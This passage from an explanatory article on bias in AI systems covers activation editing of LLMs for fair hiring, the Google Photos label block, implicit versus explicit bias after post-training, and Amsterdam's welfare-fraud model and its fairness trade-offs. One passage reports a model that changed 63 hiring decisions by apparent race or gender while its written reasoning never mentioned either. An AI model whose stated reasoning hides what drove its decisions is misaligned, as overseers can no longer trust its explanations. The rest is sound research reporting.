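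Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did measure decisions, and they report the strongest success of any edit described here. They gave language models real information-technology résumés and asked whether to interview each candidate. Like earlier researchers who tested human employers, they changed only the name, to suggest a Black or white man or woman.

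All the prompts told the models not to discriminate, in one of four ways ranging from a brief legal reminder to a detailed set of fairness principles. With short, simple prompts, these instructions worked and the gaps were small. Then Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Adding details about Meta widened the racial gap in the model Mistral Small from 2 percentage points to 11. Three leading commercial models had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. These gaps disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

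Across all the models and prompts, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description was the cause, but the gaps remained about as large after they removed it. The models' written reasoning did not reveal this bias. One model changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but it never mentioned either as a reason.

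To remove the gaps, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' activations, which are the representations that pass between layers while a model processes a text. They first ran each model on a set of artificial decision scenarios that differed in the person's race or gender. For each layer, they calculated the average activation for each of two groups, m₁ and m₂, and a direction between them:

u = (m₁ − m₂) / σ, rescaled to length 1

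The division by σ, the standard deviation of each number in the activations, keeps numbers that vary widely from dominating the direction. Next they found the midpoint between the two groups along u:

b = (m₁ · u + m₂ · u) / 2

While the model read a résumé, they replaced each activation v with

v − (v · u − b) u

If the groups average 2 and 6 along u, the midpoint is 4. Activations at 1 and 7 both move to 4, so later calculations receive the same value. The researchers did this for race and gender together, at every layer and for every piece of the text. Simple projection would instead set the value to zero, which may be far from anything the model normally produces. In early trials, projection left some models unable to give valid answers.

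Because it divides by σ, the edit does not generally make the groups' averages equal, so it lacks LEACE's guarantee and the evidence for it is experimental. Karvonen and Marks tested it on four models that anyone can download. With the realistic prompts, the largest racial gap among these models was 11 points before the edit. The edit usually brought gaps below 1 point and always below 2.5. It did not require knowing which group a model favoured, whereas a fixed bonus for Black candidates would have made these gaps larger.

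Karvonen and Marks also tested the edit on résumés without names. They added a line saying that the candidate belonged to an alumni network, either of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or of Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, so deleting names, as some employers do, would not have removed this bias. The edit greatly reduced it. The directions came from scenarios that did not involve these colleges, so removing them would have had little effect if the models had been responding only to the colleges' prestige or region, and not to race.

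The cost to general ability varied. Karvonen and Marks measured it with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects.

| Model | Score before the edit | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

In settings where the models had not been biased, the share of candidates they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

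An employer can use this method only with access to the model's activations. Companies that offer models online do not normally give customers that access, so they would have to make the edit themselves. The study also covered only two races and two genders, and most of its prompts had no detailed job description. An earlier, similar edit by Nguyen and Tan roughly halved racial bias in two small models but generalised poorly to prompts with different wording. Karvonen and Marks took their directions from artificial scenarios and tested them on real résumés partly to check for that weakness, which makes their result more convincing.

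### Evidence from 2026

Studies from 2026 are relevant to parts of this result, but they do not repeat the edit. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) supports the finding about which candidates the models favour. It compares fourteen models on résumés with Black and white names. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, called back white candidates 2.1 points more often. No model released from July 2024 onwards significantly favoured white candidates. Several significantly favoured Black candidates, including a small Llama model, which did so by 3.0 points. Developers who tested only for prejudice against Black candidates would have missed these gaps.

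*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identifies an internal direction for how expert a person seems. Pushing activations along this direction noticeably changed hiring decisions in all the models tested. Without this intervention, only the Gemma models' decisions tracked perceived expertise, while the Llama models' decisions depended on other attributes. An edit that removes the main cause of bias in one family of models may therefore miss it in another.

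In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had less success with a related technique. They looked for directions behind several human-like errors, including relying on stereotypes when a question gave too little information, and subtracted those directions while the model ran. This reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. A large Llama model kept almost all of its general ability, but a Qwen model lost up to 19 points when the researchers corrected its errors of judgement.

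The directions in the two models were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.01, so developers would have to find them separately for each model. Errors of judgement may also be harder to remove than a response to race or gender. A model can often assess a résumé without knowing the candidate's race, but removing an error in how it estimates probabilities may also remove parts of the network it needs to estimate them.

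### When a model needs the attribute

Erasing an attribute is harmful when the right answer depends on it. Bolukbasi and colleagues kept gender in words whose meaning includes it. People who rated their embedding's analogies judged "she is to ovarian cancer as he is to prostate cancer" to be appropriate. A medical model without access to a patient's sex could recommend the wrong screening test or overlook a possible pregnancy.

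An overall score can hide such damage, just as it can hide errors on a small group. If 1% of an exam's questions depend on the patient's sex, a fall in accuracy on them from 80% to 50% lowers the overall score by only 0.3 points. Three of the four models that Karvonen and Marks edited lost more than that on MMLU.

Erasing an attribute can do much more harm when a model uses it all the time. *LEACE* describes an experiment that erased grammatical information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from every layer of several language models. In one of them, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas erasing the same number of random directions had no effect. Similarly, if a wrinkle-scoring program like the one on Beauty.AI's jury relied on skin colour to tell wrinkles from shadows, erasing skin colour could make its scores less fair.

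He and colleagues measured how much erasure reduced a classifier's ability to detect a collapsed lung, using 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The attribute they erased was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition that reveals something about the patient's medical history. Before erasure, a linear classifier ranked a random X-ray with a collapsed lung above a random one without it 90.7% of the time. After LEACE, it did so 73.1% of the time.

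The erasure most affected the results for patients who already had a tube. The classifier had ranked their X-rays above those of patients with neither the condition nor a tube about 95% of the time, and after the erasure it did so 61% of the time. Some of that loss is welcome, because a classifier that looks for tubes is using a shortcut that cannot help untreated patients. But the figure for untreated patients also fell, from 88.6% to 80.8%. After the erasure, a small neural network did much better than the classifier, at 89.7% overall, because it could use non-linear information that LEACE had left in place.

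He and colleagues then changed the edit so that it made averages equal only among patients with the same diagnosis. This restored the linear classifier to 86.5%. The new edit was no worse than LEACE at hiding the tubes, but neither method hid them well. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the strongest classifiers still ranked a patient with a tube above one without about 77% of the time, compared with 87% before any erasure.

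Developers can also limit when an edit applies. Bolukbasi and colleagues changed the stored vectors, so the edit affects every program that uses the new embedding. Karvonen and Marks changed activations only while the model was running and left its parameters unchanged. A hospital could therefore switch their edit on when the model processes job applications and off when it processes patients' records.

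## Suppressing bias with filters, instructions and further training

Editing a model's representations requires finding the right direction and checking what else the edit changes. Companies often take the quicker approach of stopping the model from giving certain answers. They can filter the answers, instruct the model to avoid prejudice, or train it further on examples of better answers.

### The label that Google Photos withheld

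In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) quotes an executive who also promised "longer-term fixes", including better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

Eight years later, The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas* (2023) described a test of the app on 44 pictures. Searches for cats and kangaroos worked, but searches for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans and monkeys found nothing, even though the collection included them. Lemurs were the only primates the app could find. Apple's photo app had much the same gap. A Google spokesman said that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

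Blocking the word "gorilla" alone might not have been enough. If the software scored a photograph of a person 0.5 for "gorilla", 0.3 for "chimpanzee" and 0.2 for "person", removing "gorilla" would leave "chimpanzee" as the highest-scoring label, which is just as insulting. The filter would have to remove every such label, and then nobody could search for any of those animals.

Such a filter changes what users see but leaves the model as it was. When reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, another of the company's products, it did not name the animal but returned pictures of other gorillas. Two former employees told The New York Times that the original error arose because the training data had too few photographs of Black people. Years later, according to a person familiar with the incident, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal tests. Google fixed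 that problem before release, but the block in Photos had not prevented it.

The block may still have been the right choice. Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label "at least for a while". Suppose the app would insult ten people a day, and the harm of one insult equals the benefit of 100,000 successful gorilla searches. Then the block is worthwhile unless users make more than a million such searches a day. If a better model made only one such error a day, the threshold would fall to 100,000 searches. But users cannot report errors in a label they never see, so the company has to run its own tests to learn when it can lift the block.

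It is unclear whether the block is still in place. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS* states that it remained "nearly a decade later", but describes no test. The app has also changed since 2023, and Gemini language models now help with complex searches, according to Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance*. Google still blocks some searches. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reported in August that neither the Gemini-powered search nor the older one returned results for "cannabis", even where the drug is legal.

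### Answers that no list can cover

A list of forbidden words is less useful when a product writes whole sentences. In August 2026 a Reddit user noticed odd replies from AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above Google's search results. Tangermann and Christian (2026) tried the searches themselves for *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*. The product responded to "I'm alone with an African" by advising users who felt unsafe to lock the door and call the emergency services. It gave similar advice about people from many countries, including India. *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the advice differed starkly by nationality and that accusations of racial bias had spread widely in the French media.

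That advice contains no offensive words, and a filter that blocked it would fail people in danger, for whom it is a good reply. The bias lies in which nationalities prompt the warning, so an engineer can detect it only by comparing replies to searches that are identical except for the nationality. The warnings may even have come from training meant to make the product careful, though neither report establishes the cause.

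### How training can change answers and leave associations

Post-training can teach a model to respond well to many different sentences, including ones that no programmer listed. But it may do this by teaching the model to recognise a sensitive question, without weakening the association that would otherwise have shaped the answer. A simplified model has two parts:

log-odds of a stereotyped answer = association − guard × recognition

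Recognition is 1 if the model treats the question as being about race and 0 if it does not. If the association is 2 and there is no guard before post-training, the model gives the stereotyped answer 88% of the time. Developers could reduce this to 5% on questions about race by lowering the association to −3, or by leaving it at 2 and adding a guard of 5. Ordinary post-training penalises a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Lowering the association would change answers to many kinds of questions, whereas the guard changes only the answers to questions that the model recognises as being about race. Training may therefore favour the guard, in which case the model will still give the stereotyped answer 88% of the time when recognition is 0.

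Researchers look for such a gap by comparing explicit and implicit tests. In an explicit test, they ask the model about groups openly, for example whether it agrees that one race is more dangerous. In an implicit test, they give it a task that does not look like a question about bias, such as sorting words into pairs.

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024) made widely known the gap between language models' direct answers about race and their hidden associations. The models gave fairly positive answers when asked directly about Black people. When given text in African American English and asked about its writer, with no mention of race, they chose far more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. Training on human preferences widened the gap because it improved the direct answers but left the hidden associations in place. *Explicitly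 unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai et al., 2025) adapted the Implicit Association Test into written prompts and found stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health in eight models that had been through post-training.

### One model before and after post-training

These results came mostly from finished models. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared Meta's Llama 3 70B before and after post-training, so both versions had the same pretraining. Hofmann and Bai co-wrote the paper, so it extends their earlier work but is not an independent check on it.

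The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts in matched pairs. An implicit prompt asked the model to assign "black" and "white" to words such as "wallet" and "revolver". The explicit version asked how far the model agreed that black is related to revolver and white to wallet. Other prompts used pleasant and unpleasant words, or words about guilt and innocence.

| | Before post-training | After post-training | Score of an unbiased model |
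|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% | About 0% |
| Implicit: pairs "black" with the bad word | 64.1% | 91.4% | About 50% |

Post-training thus moved the model towards the ideal on the explicit test and away from it on the implicit one. But the scores from before post-training are hard to interpret, because a pretrained model has not yet learned to follow instructions and could score close to 50% on either test by answering almost at random. If it chose at random on 70% of the implicit prompts and gave the stereotyped pairing on 97% of the rest, it would score 64.1%. In that case, post-training might have taught the model to do the task consistently, revealing an association that was already strong.

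Sun and colleagues propose a different cause. "Black" and "white" can refer to races or colours. They suggest that post-training made the model less likely to interpret the words as races when the context is ambiguous, so its safeguards did not activate.

To test this, they gave the smaller Llama 3 8B a prompt asking whether a masked word referred to race or color, and replaced the activations for that word with activations for "black" or "white" taken from the test prompts. Then they measured how much the probability of each answer rose, and subtracted the rise for "race" from the rise for "color". With activations from the implicit prompts, the difference was 0.188 after post-training and −0.022 before it. When the test prompt made clear that "black" and "white" meant colors, the post-trained model's difference was almost the same, at 0.189. When the test prompt used names such as DeShawn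 and Jake, the difference was −0.345, so the model could still represent race when the context was clear.

This is good evidence that post-training changed how the model interprets the two words, but it explains the rise in implicit bias less well. Inactive safeguards would leave the post-trained model unprotected, yet the pretrained model had no such safeguards and still showed less implicit bias. Something else must have strengthened the pairing or made it more consistent.

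The colour reading also raises doubt about what the test measures. English has many phrases in which black is bad, such as "black mood" and "blacklist", and revolvers are often black. When the researchers said explicitly that the words were colours, the 70B model paired "black" with the bad word 93.6% of the time, close to the 91.4% in the original test. When they used names instead, it paired the Black names with the bad words only 38.5% of the time, a lean in the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues count any pairing as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. The original result is a bias by that definition, but it is weak evidence that the model associates Black people with crime.

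### Making the model more aware of race

Sun and colleagues reasoned that if safeguards depend on recognising race, strengthening the idea of race in a model should reduce bias. This is the reverse of Karvonen and Marks's approach to hiring, which erased race from a model's activations. Sun and colleagues recorded the 8B model's activations for "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white", and substituted them while the model answered the implicit prompts. Stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The substitution worked best in the model's early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18.

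Further training worked better. The researchers trained the model on 431 questions that used "black" and "white" ambiguously, with answers that treated the words as races. Adjusting only the first 20 layers reduced the stereotyped pairings to 42.3% and agreement with explicit stereotypes from 61.1% to 11.5%. Adjusting all 32 layers reduced explicit agreement to 0.5%, but the model then gave no definite answer to 16.8% of questions, compared with 0.7% originally and 3.7% after the early-layer training.

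Some of this improvement may have come from the content of the answers. One answer was that Black and white employees experience workplace policies differently because of disparities in enforcement and corporate bias. A model trained on such text learns about discrimination as well as the meaning of "black". Substituting activations, which isolates the proposed cause better, had about half the effect.

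The 8B model was also an odd choice for studying the gap. It agreed with 61.1% of the explicit stereotypes before the remedy, so it lacked the 70B model's combination of good explicit answers and bad implicit ones. The researchers did not try the remedy on the 70B model.

Depending on the task, it can make sense to erase information about race from a model or to emphasise it. A hiring model can usually do without an applicant's race, but a model that moderates online comments needs to recognise references to race to identify racist comments.

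### What a score leaves out

Refusals complicate any comparison between explicit and implicit tests. For *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), Kumar, Gupta and colleagues gave seven recent models about 45,000 prompts covering nine kinds of bias, including caste, religion and accent. All the authors work for Enkrypt AI, a security vendor with a commercial interest in finding that models' built-in safeguards fall short.

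In their main example, a model refuses to say whether a Brahmin or a Chamar (historically a high caste and a low one) should lead a temple committee. But the same model fills the blank in "The ____ person was considered pure and sacred" with "Brahmin". They generalise from such cases in their abstract, writing that models counter stereotypes on explicit tasks but reproduce them on implicit ones.

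The detailed results do not fit that summary well. The stereotype score is

stereotyped choices / prompts that the model answered

so a refusal does not count in the model's favour, even when refusing is the best response. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of the prompts that asked it to choose between groups for a role or resource, and gave the stereotyped answer to all the rest, for a score of 1.00. When completing sentences, an implicit task, it refused 1.6% and scored 0.574. This is the largest gap that Kumar and colleagues highlight, and it runs the opposite way from their summary. Counting refusals as unbiased answers narrows it but does not reverse it:

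| GPT-5.4-mini | Score without refusals | Stereotyped share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between groups (explicit) | 1.00 | 77% |
| Completing sentences (implicit) | 0.574 | 56% |

On another explicit task, judging which of two scenarios was more plausible, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did counter stereotypes, with a score of 0.156. The results therefore support the narrower claim that a model's score depends heavily on the task. Part of that dependence may come from the scoring, because GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers to the open-ended tasks, including its own.

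A finding about praise is more convincing because it comes from comparing prompts of the same kind. Models refused 8.7% of fill-in-the-blank prompts that asked them to link a caste with a negative word such as "polluted", but only 1.0% of those with a positive word such as "pure". For race, the figures were 13.6% and 3.4%. Calling one group pure implies that others are less so, and the safeguards mostly failed to catch this. Still, a stereotyped answer may not always be an error. Hindu tradition did consider Brahmins pure, so a model that completes the sentence that way may be reporting a prejudice without endorsing it.

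### When the associations form

If post-training mainly blocks the expression of biased associations, those associations should form during pretraining and remain after post-training. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* on more than 780 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training). They used two collections of sentence pairs in which one sentence fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher length-adjusted probability.

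These are the scores of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on one of the collections:

| Stage | All 1,677 pairs | Race | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% | 52.6% | 38.4% |
| 0.5% of the way through pretraining | 54.9% | 55.5% | 46.3% |
| 7% | 58.1% | 58.5% | 50.9% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% | 59.5% | 53.2% |
| Just before post-training | 59.8% | 60.0% | 53.2% |
| Finished assistant | 59.7% | 56.3% | 57.9% |

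Nearly two thirds of the rise in the overall score during pretraining happened in the first 0.5% of steps, while the model was also learning basic language skills. The overall score barely changed in post-training, but the score for race fell by 3.7 points and the score for nationality rose by 4.6. The score for sexual orientation fell by 7.5 points, though that amounts to only seven of 93 pairs.

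The rise in the score during training is more informative than its distance from 50%. Before training, the model preferred the stereotyped sentence in only 21% of the pairs about religion. Its parameters were random, so it had no stereotypes, and the wording of the sentences must account for the low score. The finished assistant scored 44% on those pairs, more than double the starting point, although compared with 50% that looks like a slight lean against stereotypes.

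Yahia and colleagues also counted how often the relevant words occurred within 40 words of each other in samples of the training text. Early in training, the models more often began to prefer the stereotyped sentence when its words were more strongly linked in the text. This fits the earlier account of how the way words are used affects the distances between them in an embedding.

In other experiments, researchers compared small models before and after post-training. They added noise to the word that named the group, which disrupted the model's preference, and then restored one internal activation at a time to see which brought the preference back. Activations from the pretrained model restored the post-trained model's preference about as well as its own activations did. Post-training had therefore kept much the same internal representation of the stereotype, though it changed the strength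 of some preferences. Stereotypes about professions grew 14.1% stronger in OLMo 2 and 9.7% stronger in Qwen2.5, but 8.9% weaker in Llama 3.2.

The paper concludes that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining, but its results suggest that this would be difficult. Removing Reddit text brought gender scores closer to 50% in both collections, but moved race scores in opposite directions in the two. Ten models trained identically from different random starting points differed by up to 19 points on stereotypes about physical appearance, although scores for that category are bound to be noisy because it has only 72 pairs.

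The conclusion is also broader than the evidence supports. All the models had 13 billion parameters or fewer, and the main tests compared the probabilities the models assigned to sentences rather than examining their replies to users. Training aimed at removing these associations might work even if a developer's usual post-training does not.

### Teaching a model to revise its answer

*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent results for targeted methods. It adapts five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people, such as taking another person's perspective or attending to the individual instead of the group. Each technique becomes a three-step procedure. In counter-stereotypical imaging, for example, the model checks whether a stereotype is present, imagines a person who defies it, and adds concrete details about that person.

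The researchers put an example of the procedure in the prompt, trained models on 500 worked examples, or had a model answer freely and then revise its answer by following the steps. They tested these methods and eleven existing ones on three models and five bias benchmarks. Revision alone and revision after training had the two best average ranks on every model. At best, average bias was 2 points from the unbiased value, with 90% accuracy on separate reasoning tests. Kinds of bias that the examples had not covered also fell by up to 14.8 points, which suggests the models had learned more than a list of approved answers.

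Training alone produced only modest gains, so most of the improvement depends on the model following the procedure each time it answers. This takes extra computation, and the original associations can still influence answers if someone omits the step. All five techniques worked about equally well, so the choice of psychological technique may matter less than having the model check its answer.

Asking a model to correct its own answers can make them worse. In *Self-Debias*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked four ordinary models to do this, and the models' average scores over six fairness tests and two tests of general ability fell by 6.5 to 13.5 points. Models that the researchers had specially trained to correct themselves gained up to half a point. In another experiment, the researchers forced models to begin their reasoning with a biased step. The models wrote something like "Wait"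 or "But" in 12% to 33% of cases, and usually still reached a biased conclusion.

Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of model cannot fully explain the disagreement. The instructions differed, and the detailed steps that Raj and colleagues gave the model were much more specific than an ordinary request to correct an answer. The scoring also differed. Both teams used BBQ, a benchmark of questions about two people, such as whether a janitor or a scientist failed classes at school. In half of the questions the text gives the answer, and in the other half the right response is that nobody can tell. A model that always says "can't tell" shows no bias but is right only half the time. Feng and colleagues measured accuracy, which fell from 69.8% to 50.2% when Llama corrected itself. Raj and colleagues measured bias, which would count the same shift toward "can't tell" as a success. Their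 reasoning tests give some protection against this, but those tests don't cover social groups, where a model is most likely to become too cautious.

### Do implicit tests predict decisions?

The gap between explicit and implicit tests matters most if the hidden associations affect how a model treats people. Bai and colleagues found that models with stronger implicit associations also made more biased choices when asked to decide between two people. Hofmann and colleagues found that models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English, or sentence them to death, in hypothetical trials. Both studies tested decisions in short prompts, and nobody was relying on the answers.

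Résumé tests conflict with word tests. Sun and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B paired "black" with bad words 97.3% of the time. But *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that a small Llama model called Black applicants back more often than white ones, and Karvonen and Marks found gaps in the same direction in other families of models. An employer who relied on the word test would have guarded against the wrong bias. The test with names, which leaned slightly in favour of Black people, would have been a better guide.

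Explicit tests are not a safe substitute, since the models Karvonen and Marks studied discriminated when given realistic prompts, despite instructions not to. Both kinds of test may fail because they measure responses to a few artificial phrases, while a hiring decision depends on the whole prompt.

Comparing models could show whether implicit scores and decisions rise and fall together, but it would take many models. With 20, a correlation of 0.4 could easily be due to chance. A more direct experiment would change the associations in one model and look for a change in its decisions. Sun and colleagues already have a way to change the associations, since their training cut stereotyped pairings from 97.3% to 42.3%. They tested its effect on explicit statements and on BBQ, but not on decisions about résumés. If the training left hiring decisions unchanged, the word test would predict them poorly,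 even when it showed a large gap.

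## Conflicting measures of fairness and Amsterdam's welfare model

The best test of a repaired model is how it treats people once it is in use, but outsiders rarely see the results. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few independent evaluations exist of the systems governments use for welfare and employment. The city of Amsterdam allowed one of Smart Check, a model it had built to select welfare applications for investigation. It gave journalists the model, its documentation and summary results, and they published their analysis in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

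### From the first model to the pilot

In Amsterdam, caseworkers read each welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and be right more often. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), officials expected Smart Check to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

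The model calculated a risk score from 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which lets people see how each feature affects the score. The model flagged applications scoring above 0.56 as "investigation-worthy". Its training labels came from 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that these labels depended partly on employees' interpretation, so the model could learn any prejudice in those judgments.

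The city decided to equalise the false positive share, the proportion of each group that is wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. In its first test, on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers for comparison, which few organisations do, and found that they erred in the opposite direction.

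To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. It gave investigation-worthy examples less weight if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one, and did the reverse for examples that had not warranted investigation. In tests, the new model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants about equally often. The city did not try to correct other differences. Among people who should not have been flagged, full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be flagged, and reweighting widened that gap.

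In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, but the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system, gives April to July. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

| | Gender wrongly flagged more often | Nationality wrongly flagged more often |
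|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women | Dutch |
| First model | Men (14% more often) | Non-Dutch (about 30% more often) |
| Reweighted model in tests | Men | About equal |
| Reweighted model in the pilot | Women (22% more often) | Dutch |

The pilot also led to more investigations, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. Members of the team had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city shelved the whole project in the autumn of 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

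### How each group fared worse on one measure

The city's choice of measure affected which group seemed to need protection. These are the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

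Among applicants who should not have been flagged, the model flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. But its flags were more likely to be wrong when the applicant was Dutch. Non-Dutch and Dutch applicants could therefore each cite a correct figure to argue that the model was biased against their group.

This can happen because the two groups have different base rates, meaning the shares of people labeled investigation-worthy. Both measures count the same wrongly flagged people, so dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of the group who should not be flagged. That share is 13.70 / 25.86, or 53%, for Dutch applicants and 17.68 / 43.88, or 40%, for non-Dutch applicants, so the base rates are about 47% and 60%.

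Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an identity that connects the base rate with the errors. Written with the false discovery rate, it is

FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

where

- FPR is the false positive rate
- p is the base rate
- FDR is the false discovery rate
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people who should be flagged whom the model misses.

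The identity follows from counting. The model correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying that share by FDR/(1 − FDR), the number of wrong flags for each correct one, gives the share it wrongly flags, and dividing the result by 1 − p gives the false positive rate.

The figures above imply that the first model missed 55.6% of the Dutch applicants it should have flagged and 40.8% of the non-Dutch ones. Putting these into the identity gives back the reported false positive rates:

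- Dutch: 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444 = 0.259
- Non-Dutch: 1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592 = 0.439

The first factor, which depends only on the base rate, is 1.67 times as large for non-Dutch applicants. If the model had had the same false discovery rate for both groups and the same false negative rate for both, its false positive rate would still have been 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch ones.

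All of this assumes the labels are correct. If a sixth of the non-Dutch applicants labelled "investigation-worthy" had been labelled wrongly, the true base rate among non-Dutch applicants would be about 50%, and most of the conflict between the measures would come from labelling errors.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Chouldechova derived the identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely American defendants are to reoffend. The newsroom ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the program's maker, answered that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both claims were correct. Among the 6,150 defendants in the data, all from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants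 reoffended.

If two groups have different base rates, and a classifier flags some cases correctly and some wrongly in each, the identity implies that its false discovery rate, false positive rate and false negative rate cannot all be equal across the groups. When the last two factors in the identity are the same for both groups and the first differs, the false positive rates must differ.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores that estimate probabilities. The first of its three conditions is that scores are calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people who score 0.3 really belong to the class the model predicts. The second is that people who belong to that class have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who don't belong to it also have the same average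 score in both groups. All three conditions can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

A short calculation shows why. Call the average score y for people in the class and x for everyone else. If the scores are calibrated, they average p over the whole group, so

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which means p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y)

If both groups have the same x and y, they must also have the same p. The only exception is x = 0 and y = 1, when every prediction is certain and correct.

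Lighthouse Reports draws a stronger conclusion from this mathematics. It compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. Neither proof implies that, and Amsterdam's own figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had taken the first model's flags for non-Dutch applicants and cancelled 30% of them at random. On average, the gaps between the groups would have changed as follows:

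| | Dutch | Non-Dutch, before and after | Gap in percentage points, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% → 37.1% | 18.5 → 2.5 |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% → 12.4% | 4.0 → 1.3 |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% → 30.7% | 18.0 → 4.9 |
| False negative rate | 55.6% | 40.8% → 58.5% | 14.8 → 2.9 |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% → 33.3% | 6.3 → 6.3 |

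Four gaps shrink and the fifth stays the same. This would be a poor policy, because two thirds of the cancelled flags would have been correct and the city would have had to treat people differently by nationality. But it shows that improving one measure need not worsen another. The proofs rule out only reducing all the gaps to zero. Amsterdam's reweighting widened the gap in false discovery rates, but that was a result of this particular repair and was not mathematically necessary.

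In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) studied how far a model can satisfy several fairness measures at once if people accept small differences between groups. They point out that officials may accept a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points, depending on the decision. Using calculations and five real datasets, they found many possible models whose false positive, false negative and false discovery rates were all nearly equal across groups, even when the base rates differed moderately. Someone who knows the base rates and has chosen a tolerance can work out in advance whether such a model is mathematically possible, though finding one also requires informative data.

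Kleinberg and colleagues proved that nearly satisfying their conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. This is consistent with Bell and colleagues' findings, because the proof concerns what happens as the tolerance shrinks towards zero. The acceptable size of the gap is a moral question, since even a difference of five points can mean many needless investigations in a large city.

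### Why the bias might have reversed

The conflict between measures does not explain the pilot's results, because the city looked at who was wrongly flagged both before and after, and the direction of the difference between groups changed. Several causes are possible, and the published results do not show which mattered most.

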